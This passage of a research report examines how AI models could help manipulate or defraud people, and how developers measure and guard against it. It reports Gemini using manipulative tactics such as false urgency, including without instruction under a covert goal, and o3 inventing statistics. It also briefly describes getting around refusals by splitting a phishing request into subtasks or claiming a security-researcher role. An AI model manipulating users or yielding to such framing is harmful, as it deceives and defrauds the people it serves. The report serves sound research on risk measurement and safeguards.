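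*SoK*, a review of AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), cites a figure of $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. The figure probably misses many AI-written messages, because few victims can tell who or what wrote a message. It may also overstate the effect of AI, since some of those victims would have lost their money to a human-written message. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years. The two figures measure different things, but the losses attributed to AI are clearly a very small part of known fraud.

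Chen and colleagues also cite an industry estimate that 82.6 percent of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. Many honest people now write emails with AI too, so a high share would not show that AI made the fraud more successful. The review also cites industry click rates of up to 54 percent for phishing with AI and about 12 percent for traditional phishing. Heiding and colleagues found the same two rates in an experiment with 101 volunteers. If the industry figures come from that experiment, they are not independent evidence about real attacks.

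Trends in official statistics are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The FBI received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and about 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it was available for little more than the last year of that period. People may also have become more willing to report phishing. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* (2026) covers a Consumer Reports study that attributes a steep rise in scams to AI, but a count of encounters cannot show how many of those scams would have happened without AI.

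The same problem affects claims about tailoring. Czybik and colleagues cite a report by Barracuda Networks, a security company, which found that spear phishing made up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 percent of data breaches. Much of that difference could come from which organisations attackers choose and how hard they try, rather than from what they know about the target. Attackers tailor messages mainly when the target is valuable, and they probably put more work into the rest of the attack as well.

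Chat logs from raided scam compounds could provide better evidence. If some teams began using AI earlier than others, investigators could compare how much money each team took per worker and per victim before and after the change. If the logs also recorded what workers had learned about each person, investigators could check whether the AI's replies used that information and whether victims who had revealed more about themselves lost more money.

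## How to measure the risk

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone manipulate or defraud people has to measure four things that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the user model | Compare the model's guesses about people with what they report about themselves |
| Use of the user model | Swap one person's profile for another's and see whether the message changes to fit |
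| Gain from target knowledge | Subtract the success rate without a profile from the success rate with a true one |
| Propensity to manipulate | Count the replies that contain manipulative tactics nobody asked for |

A high score on one measure does not imply a high score on the others. The AI car sellers had accurate information about buyers but used it only to make concessions, so their gain was negative. A chatbot that tells every customer an offer ends tonight manipulates constantly while knowing nothing about them. A persuader who learns that someone cares about animals and then makes an honest argument about farming may gain a lot from that knowledge without manipulating them.

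A model's propensity to manipulate also differs from its willingness to manipulate on request, and that willingness matters more to a criminal. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. GPT and Claude models had improved since an earlier test, while Gemini had got worse.

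### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, measured efficacy and propensity together. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025.

Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini for at least five turns or read a set of cards, and rated it again. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements. Both Gemini and the cards favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

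The researchers gave Gemini a covert goal in every conversation, such as turning the person against a policy. In one group, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

An AI judge then searched the public policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on outside sources, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the goal.

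The 8.8 percent rate shows that Gemini sometimes manipulates without being told to, but it had a covert goal that manipulation could serve. The rate was 1.9 percent in a separate set of conversations, where a language model played the user and Gemini's only task was to help that user decide. That lower rate is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side from Gemini or the cards changed sides. The odds ratios in brackets compare each Gemini group with the people who read the cards.

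| Domain | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In public policy, 174 card readers changed sides and 379 did not, so the odds were 174/379, or 0.46. When Gemini had only the goal, 232 people changed sides and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. The share of people who changed sides rose from 31 to 46 percent, an increase of a little under half, not 83 percent.

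In public policy, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who changed sides was not significantly different (49 percent when it was told to and 46 percent when it was not, p = .40). The share whose existing opinion became much stronger did not differ significantly either. So counting tactics is a poor way to estimate how many people a model will persuade. The tactics may still have an effect, because with about 500 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points fewer people changing sides to 10 points more.

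The instruction to manipulate did lead to significantly more belief change on three of the four measures in finance and health, including the share of people who switched supplements (55 against 41 percent). Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in public policy, where they had checked the AI judge, so these differences can't be compared with the number of tactics used. Only one of the two groups had a version of Gemini with instructions not to deceive, so the groups also differed in more than tactics.

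The counts are rough. The judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent on a harder set drawn from replies that an earlier version had flagged. The eight tactics also leave out plain fabrication. The statistics o3 invented in MindGames would not have counted unless o3 had also used them in one of the listed tactics, such as frightening people.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on outside sources. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

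The choice of cards also affects the odds ratios. In the health studies, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and 58 percent of readers who already leaned toward the cards' position became much more convinced. In the finance studies, the cards looked like analysts' opinions, and the figure was only 17 percent. Gemini's apparent strength in finance and weakness in health may therefore partly reflect the cards it was compared with. Results also varied by country, mostly between India and the other two. Participants in India were more likely to sign petitions or give up money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more convinced.

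This experiment does not isolate how much Gemini gained from knowing about its targets. Nobody gave it a profile, so it could learn about people only by talking to them. A conversation also differs from a set of cards in its length, the facts it presents and the attention it demands, any of which could account for the difference in results. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future research. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google has released the materials, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with profiles added.

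### A design that isolates target knowledge

A better test would randomly assign people to six groups, combining three profile conditions (the person's own profile, another participant's or none) with two formats (a single message or a conversation). The model's other instructions would be the same in every group, including one to adapt to whatever it knows about the person. The borrowed profile should come from someone with the same starting opinion, or the model might argue against a view the person doesn't hold.

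| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| True profile minus no profile, single message | The gain when the model cannot learn anything else |
| True profile minus no profile, conversation | The head start that a profile gives |
| No profile minus another person's profile | The cost of being wrong about someone |
| Gain in messages minus gain in conversations | How far conversation makes up for the lack of a profile |

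The same experiment could measure the other three quantities. To check accuracy, the researchers would ask the model to guess facts about each person after a conversation in which it had no profile, then compare its guesses with the person's own answers. To check whether the model used a profile, they would show judges a message and two profiles and ask which person the message was written for. If the judges were right only half the time, the model would have made no visible use of the profile. An AI judge could count manipulative tactics as before, with fabrication added to the list.

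The main outcome should be something people do against their own interests. For example, participants could receive a $5 bonus and a fact sheet showing that an investment loses money on average, and the model would then try to persuade them to invest. The researchers would measure how much each person invested and refund everyone afterwards. This is closer to fraud than the finance task in Google DeepMind's experiment, where people staked their bonus on the mix of funds they chose, whether or not Gemini had recommended it.

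A follow-up a month later would show whether the effect lasts, but it raises an ethical problem, because researchers who have deceived people normally tell them so straight away. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which should undo much of the persuasion that a follow-up would measure. One solution is to have the model use only true arguments in the follow-up groups. Another is to delay the explanation, which an ethics committee might accept if only a few dollars were at stake and participants got them back.

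### How many people it takes

Small effects need very large experiments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 16 × variance / (effect)².

The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the standard deviation of final opinions is 25 points on a 100-point scale, the variance is 625, and 16 × 625 is 10,000.

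In the largest political experiments, the gain from personal information was 0.43 points. Detecting a gain that small would take about 54,000 people per group (10,000 / 0.43²), or around 325,000 across all six groups. The same experiments found an effect of 2.29 points for an instruction to focus on facts, which would take about 1,900 people per group to detect.

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask for people's opinions before the conversation. Someone who strongly supports a policy beforehand will probably still support it afterwards, whatever the model writes, and statistical adjustment can remove this predictable part of the variation in final opinions. If *r* is the correlation between opinions before and after, the number of participants needed falls to (1 − *r*²) times the original.

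| Effect to detect | No adjustment | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 points | 54,000 | 34,600 | 19,500 |
| 2.29 points | 1,900 | 1,200 | 690 |

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,035 people who discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o. The changes in their beliefs had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the ratings before and after the discussion each had a standard deviation of 25, the correlation between them would be about 0.6. Opinions on familiar political issues may be steadier, in which case the last column would be more realistic for them.

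Testing whether the gain differs between messages and conversations takes twice as many people per group as detecting a gain of the same size in either one, because it compares four averages instead of two.

The variance of a yes-or-no action is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who take it. In the public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 12.1 percent of people who read cards donated, compared with 14.6 percent of people who talked to Gemini when it had only the goal. Detecting a difference that small would usually take about 2,900 people per group. The studies had about 1,200, so the lack of a significant result is not surprising.

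Rare actions can be easier to study than opinions because most people respond the same way, so the results vary less. If a generic message fools 0.6 percent of people and a tailored one fools 1 percent, an experiment needs about 7,900 people per group to detect the difference. A gain of that size could make cheap tailoring profitable for a fraudster, and one university phishing test can reach almost 7,900 people in total.

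Few developers will run experiments with tens of thousands of people before every release. A smaller test is still useful if the developer reports the largest gain the test cannot rule out. With 1,900 people per group and no adjustment, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.6 points, so if the test measured no gain, a true gain of 2 points would be unlikely.

### Simulated targets and real people

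Experiments that use language models instead of human participants are much cheaper, and nobody gets hurt. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had eight models play scammers and victims in 18,648 English and Chinese conversations based on ten common types of fraud. The scammer succeeded in 4.1 to 5.4 percent of conversations, depending on the language, and the victim recognised the scam in about a third or more.

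Yuan and colleagues warn that these rates do not estimate how well scams would work on real people. The simulated victims had no money to lose or loneliness to relieve, and a model's safety rules ended many conversations early. Each conversation could last at most ten turns, while a romance scam can last weeks. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to write scam messages from the first turn, so the results do not cover all the leading models.

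Simulations are more useful for studying tactics, such as how scammers escalate and whether victims respond by asking for proof or stalling. They also let researchers test behaviour that would be unethical to try on people. But a model can behave differently with simulated targets than with real people. In Google DeepMind's simulated conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of replies when instructed to and 22.3 percent when given only the goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated users behaved differently from real ones. The researchers could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions in simulations, which may explain part of the difference.

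A model that rarely persuades simulated targets may still persuade people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports only one test for harmful manipulation, a game called MakeMeSay. Grok has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of games against a small version of Grok 3, down from 13 percent for Grok 4. Because the game is simple and Grok plays it badly, xAI concludes that Grok's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk. But in MindGames, when o3 had to work out what its targets thought, it rarely persuaded a bot but often persuaded people.

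A model can also read a finished conversation and estimate how much the person's mind changed, instead of playing the target. Shen and colleagues tested this with their 1,035 participants. GPT-4o sometimes had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making a lonely person depend on it. They first tried existing prompts for detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion, but the scores had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. The best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. These prompts do not measure the effect of manipulation, though they may still detect it well.

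Asking four models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Those correlations are well above chance, but the typical error was 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 from predicting the average change for everyone. Adding demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, whose correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

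Averaging over many people cancels out some individual errors, but not systematic ones. Depending on the model and the information it had, the average prediction was between 1.6 points too low and 2.8 points too high. Most of these biases are larger than the 0.43-point gain that a test of target knowledge might need to detect. A constant bias would cancel out in a comparison of two groups, but Llama-3.1-70B overestimated belief change more when GPT-4o's hidden aim was harmful. A developer could use simulated people to choose which prompts and tactics to test, but would still need real people to estimate the gain.

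### Where developers draw the line

Several AI companies publish frameworks that state which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. The same version added lower warning levels for less severe harm in some areas, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

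Efficacy matters more than propensity in deciding whether a model has reached this threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing people's minds. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. The efficacy test had 610 participants in the UK, 421 of whom talked to a model. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, the test would have missed a difference of less than about 7 percentage points more than half the time, so it could have overlooked a real improvement.

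The threshold also concerns people who interact with the model directly. Akbulut and colleagues likewise tested Gemini as the manipulator, not as a tool for writing somebody else's messages. Workers in the scam compounds, however, used ChatGPT to draft messages that they sent themselves, so their victims never talked to it.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaving biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also left persuasion off its second list, of possible severe risks that need more research. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), the wider changes to the framework divided safety experts.

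OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old framework's highest persuasion threshold. That threshold described a model able to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would clearly be dangerous, but the threshold would have been a poor test for fraud. A scammer who can send messages for a few cents each makes money by fooling one person in a hundred, and a model could help with that long before it could persuade almost anyone.

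One of Meta's cybersecurity thresholds describes fraud more directly. It covers widespread economic damage from long-running scams, including romance-baiting, according to a comparison of the companies' thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A model would reach it by automating the whole operation, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals would charge for the same service. Considering cost is sensible, but a model could find victims and win their trust, which is most of the work in such a scam, and still fall below the threshold because people would be moving the money.

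The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess four main risks, even if their own frameworks omit some of them: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Developers usually have to test a model before anyone has suffered those outcomes, which is another reason to measure how often the model tries to manipulate.

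None of these thresholds for manipulation or scams specifies how many more people a model would have to persuade or defraud. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this for phishing with a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of different events so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. The network could combine how many messages criminals send, how many get past filters and how many recipients respond. Knowing more about the target would affect only how many recipients respond, so the network could show whether a small gain per message matters more than sending many more messages.

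## Safeguards and what each one protects against

To exploit what a model knows about someone, an attacker has to get the information, use it well and then persuade the person to act. A safeguard can interrupt any of these steps, but most need somebody's cooperation. For example, a company can limit what its chatbot remembers, but it has no control over a model that a criminal runs privately.

### Keeping information out of reach

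Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. A chatbot could save nothing unless the user asks, delete memories after a set time, and never store guesses about health or state of mind. This could greatly reduce the data stored, since ChatGPT had saved, without being asked, nearly all the memories that Dash and colleagues examined.

Limits on memory mainly protect people from someone who steals their chat history, or from a company that later decides to exploit it. They also make the model less convenient, since a user with a nut allergy has to mention it again in each conversation. The limits don't stop a model from learning about someone during a conversation, and neither does removing place names, as the Reddit test showed.

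Du and colleagues distinguish leaks of training data from the risks that arise once people use a system. Some privacy techniques address only the leaks. Differential privacy, for instance, adds random noise during training so that no single person's records affect the model much. It can make the model less useful, and it does not protect someone who types a secret into a chat.

Employers can also publish less about their staff. Click rates from the university phishing test give a rough idea of the benefit. At those rates, an attacker who sent AI-tailored emails to all 4,010 staff who had public information would get about 417 clicks. If hiding that information forced the attacker to use the generic AI-written email instead, clicks would fall by roughly a third, to about 273. The true benefit could be close to zero, because the gain from tailoring was uncertain.

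A university that wants students and collaborators to be able to find its researchers might do better to keep names and job titles online but remove lists of who works with whom. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, stated willingness to click rose most when an email added a co-worker and a shared project.

### Rules on how a model may use what it knows

Developers can train a model to refuse certain uses and ban them in their terms of service. A rule against covert goals would forbid a shop from secretly telling its assistant to steer lonely customers towards a subscription. In Google DeepMind's simulated conversations, Gemini manipulated far more often when it had a covert goal than when its only task was to help the user.

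Banning manipulative tactics while still allowing a model to pursue the goal of changing people's minds may achieve less than banning both. With real people, Gemini changed about as many minds on public policy without an instruction to manipulate as with one. A ban on tactics alone also wouldn't address the concerns of people who object to being steered in secret.

A rule against impersonation may do more to prevent phishing than a rule about personal data, because the supposed sender seemed to matter more than personal details in SpearSim. But an attacker can easily get around the impersonation rule by asking for an unsigned email and adding a co-worker's name later.

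A rule against exploiting vulnerability is harder to write, because a model can use the same fact to help someone or to exploit her. A model that notices someone is grieving should probably be gentler with her, but it shouldn't use her grief to sell her something. A developer could test for this by sending the model the same financial question with and without signs of grief. The model would fail if its advice were worse for the grieving person.

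Attackers can also get around refusals by splitting an attack into subtasks that look harmless, or by giving the model a role such as security researcher before asking for a phishing email, according to Chen and colleagues' review of AI-written phishing. The scam workers who used ChatGPT every day had less need for these tricks, because translating a friendly message is an ordinary request.

### Letting people see and correct the profile

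A chatbot could show users what it has inferred about them. Chen and colleagues at Harvard trained probes to read user traits from a model's activations and built a display called TalkTuner, which shows the system's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, with a confidence level for each. Users can correct a wrong guess, and the system then changes the model's activations and writes a new answer.

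The 19 volunteers who tried it strongly wanted to see the profile, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7. Five found it uncomfortable to see the system's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. The controls also exposed unequal treatment. One man asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three volunteers got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

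TalkTuner's display is useful for finding bias, but nobody tested whether it helps people resist persuasion. It could make them easier to persuade, since volunteers tended to trust the chatbot more when its guesses were right. Correcting a profile also makes it more accurate, which would help anyone who later misused it. TalkTuner covers only four demographic traits, and a manipulator would often care more about whether someone is lonely or in debt. A display may be more valuable for signals that people don't know they are giving, such as the heart rate data in the hidden-sensing experiment.

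A display also depends on an honest operator. A fraudster would not show a victim a panel listing her fears.

### Telling people what they are dealing with

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to change few people's opinions.

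Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support rose by 9.74 points out of 100. Almost everyone in the AI group believed the label, but the change in their support differed from that of the group with no label by only 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96.

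Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do works much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Only the information on the survey page varied between participants. The fullest disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

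| What people were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI, plus its purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because 98 to 99 percent of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. A label might matter more where people believe they are talking to a human, as in a romance scam, but a scammer has a strong incentive to leave it out.

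The fuller disclosure roughly halved the persuasive effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policy issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before, so the reduction may be smaller elsewhere. They also tested disclosure of the purpose, the method and the order to conceal only in combination. The concealment may be what put people off, in which case an honest campaign that disclosed its purpose would lose less of its effect. After the disclosure they tested, people judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, which could discourage governments from using chatbots for public health advice.

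Disclosure sometimes changes how people rate a source without changing what they do. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In another, people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. Judgements of persuasiveness are weaker evidence than a measured change in opinion.

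Warnings about personalisation have had little effect so far, though the only evidence is people's ratings of adverts. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with between 432 and 669 people, who rated real political adverts on a five-point scale. Some adverts suited the reader's personality, and half of those came with a pop-up warning that the advert seemed tailored to them. Adverts that suited the reader scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the others. The warning lowered their ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points, and only the largest reduction was statistically significant.

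Carrella and colleagues treat any effect smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero. But 0.126 points is more than half of the advantage from targeting in each of their experiments, so a warning could remove much of that advantage and still count as having no effect. It is fairer to conclude that these warnings removed a small part of the advantage, perhaps as much as a third in the last experiment. Some readers may also have taken the warning as a sign that the advert was right for them.

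### Spotting a scam across many messages

A filter that judges one message at a time will miss a scam made up of friendly messages, as the three filters did in the romance-scam study. A real friend might send most of those messages, so the evidence of a scam is in the conversation as a whole.

A system that reads a whole conversation has much more evidence about whether it is a scam than a filter that checks one message at a time. Suppose each message is only 5 percent more likely to come from a scammer than from a friend, which is too small a difference for a sensible filter to flag. After 100 such messages, the odds of a scam have multiplied by 1.05^100, or about 130. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, the probability that this one is has risen to about 12 percent. A request to invest on an unfamiliar website, if it were 50 times as likely to come from a scammer, would then raise the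 probability to about 87 percent. Real messages are not independent of one another, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

Giving a detector longer context does not guarantee that it will work well, because attackers adapt. In the phishing review, Chen and colleagues describe methods that rewrite an email to evade detection while keeping its purpose. After comparing ten detectors, they call for testing defences against many models and styles of attack.

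A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose a platform scans a million conversations, 1,000 of which are scams. A detector that catches 90 percent of scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest conversations will produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. Only about one alert in 12 will be right, so staff who act on every alert will mostly interrupt honest conversations.

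Monitoring accounts instead of single conversations can help, because a scam worker courts many people at once. Suppose the platform acts only when the same detector flags at least five of an account's 20 conversations. If false alarms were independent, about one in 700,000 honest accounts would reach that number, while almost all scammers' accounts would. In practice, false alarms would not be independent, since a dating coach might trigger the detector in every conversation. Scammers could also spread their work across accounts and companies.

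Companies would have to read intimate conversations to do any of this. A detector that potential victims choose to turn on on their own phones would intrude less on other people. It could also detect the request for money, which an AI company may never see.

### Checking before acting

The target can also interrupt an attack by checking a request through a second channel. An employee who gets an email from the finance director about new bank details can ring the director on a number from the staff directory, not one from the email. This works however much the attacker knows about the employee, unless the attacker also controls the phone line.

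Asking the suspect is a poor substitute for checking with someone else. In the week-long trust experiment, a simple explanation settled several volunteers' doubts. Romance scams are hard to check because the victim may know nobody else who has met the supposed partner. A relative or a bank clerk can still ask why someone who cannot meet in person needs money.

Payment delays give people time to make such checks. Suppose a bank holds large first payments to new recipients for a day, and 10 of every 10,000 such payments are frauds averaging $10,000. If three of the 10 victims change their minds, the delay saves $30,000, or $3 for each payment held. That may be worthwhile if most people can wait a day, but not if many are trying to complete a house purchase. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the payment, and a victim who has been courted for weeks may wait out the delay and then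 pay.

Training can teach people to treat personal details in a message as claims to verify. Such details used to be reasonable evidence that a message was genuine, because a stranger had to work to find them. Suppose 30 percent of emails from real colleagues mention a current project, but only 1 percent of phishing emails do. A mention of the project then multiplies the odds that the email is genuine by 30. If AI lets phishers mention the project in 30 percent of their emails too, the mention no longer changes the odds.

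The benefit of training is less clear. In the university test, about a quarter of people clicked on the expert's tailored emails despite earlier training and a warning to expect tests, but there was no untrained group for comparison. More encouragingly, *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that people became better at spotting adverts aimed at their personality after receiving information about it. However, Carrella and colleagues point out that this research did not measure whether the adverts became less persuasive.

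Organisations should also make it easy to report suspicious emails, because the survey by Francia and colleagues suggests that people report fewer of the detailed ones.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and some that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation (Article 5(1)(b)). Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention loneliness, so a system that exploits lonely people would more naturally fall under Article 5(1)(a).

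The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions for the first ban, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses one of the banned techniques.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
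- The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The prohibition applies even if nobody intends the distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added systems that merely have this effect when they amended the original proposal. The guidelines also mention systems that learn manipulation from their training data. The guidelines' examples include messages tailored with personal data and a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a relative in a scam. Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average person, but they can consider a particular victim when the manipulation is highly personalised.

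The ban does not cover lawful persuasion or manipulation that does little harm. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 29* describes significant harm as sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. Under the guidelines, the number of people harmed counts, but the effect on individuals must also be significant. A scam that took $10 from each of 100,000 people might therefore escape the ban, even though tailoring messages costs so little that such small targets are profitable. Ordinary fraud law would still apply, whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

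The bans have applied since February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, and the Commission acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2026, member states were still comparing their experience of the bans at a meeting of the EU's AI Board, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

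Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The AI Act's transparency rules require labels on deepfakes, including cloned voices. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and regulators need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average customer's decision. A regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose recipients. It doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for disclosing a chatbot's purpose.

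### Restricting a useful ability

Many people benefit when a model understands them. A tutor that knows which step of a proof confused a student can explain that step again. A medical assistant needs to know what drugs someone already takes, and one that mistakes a nurse for a patient may give her a helpline number instead of the dose she asked about. Scam detection also needs user models, because a payment that is normal for one customer may be suspicious for another who has never sent money abroad.

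Removing the ability would protect people even from a dishonest operator, but it may not be possible without making the model worse at understanding language. Understanding the sentence "my late husband always paid the bills" already involves inferring that the user is widowed and may be new to managing money. When Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to suppress such information in models' activations, the attempt partly backfired.

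Restricting how an assistant uses personal information keeps more of the benefit. An assistant could check a list of medicines for dangerous combinations but never pass it to a shopping tool. Somebody has to enforce the restriction, though, and the operator may profit from breaking it. An outside auditor could give the assistant two profiles that differ only in the medicines listed and check whether its shopping advice changes.

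On present evidence, restricting how general-purpose assistants use their models of users is better than banning those models. In the largest political experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points to persuasion, so a ban would make tutoring and medical advice worse while providing little protection. There is a stronger case for deleting sensitive guesses about users that serve no purpose they have asked for.

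### Attackers with their own models

Rules on one company's model don't restrict an attacker who downloads a different model. Once the model is on the attacker's computer, its developer can't see the conversations, close the account or withdraw the file. The attacker can also train it further. The phishing review by Chen and colleagues includes methods for training models on collections of phishing emails. The attacker doesn't need the best model available either, as the university test showed with small models.

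The law covers more than a company's terms of service, but offenders are hard to identify. Article 5 covers open-source systems, and the European Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal use, which would be exempt from the Act's obligations for users. Neither of these will deter a gang that operates anonymously from another continent. Company rules are still useful because some criminals use whatever is most convenient, as the scam workers did with ChatGPT.

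The table compares how useful the safeguards are against a criminal with a private model, and shows which would still be useful if personalised messages turned out to be no more persuasive than generic ones.

| Safeguard | Works against a private model | Useful if personalisation adds no persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on stored memory | Only by leaving less to steal | Yes, for privacy and against the selection of victims |
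| Fewer public staff details | Yes | Yes, by making colleagues harder to impersonate |
| Training and usage rules | No | Yes, against covert goals and fraud |
| Visible profiles | No | Mainly for finding bias |
| Disclosure of purpose | No | Yes |
| Conversation-level detection | Yes, on the victim's phone or messaging service | Yes |
| Second-channel checks and payment delays | Yes | Yes |

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, about 16 times the measured gain from personal information. The chatbot in that experiment argued with facts and evidence and had no instruction to personalise, so the protection from disclosure did not depend on personalisation.

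Limits on personal data would still offer some protection, because scammers also use that data to choose their victims, at least while courting each one is expensive.
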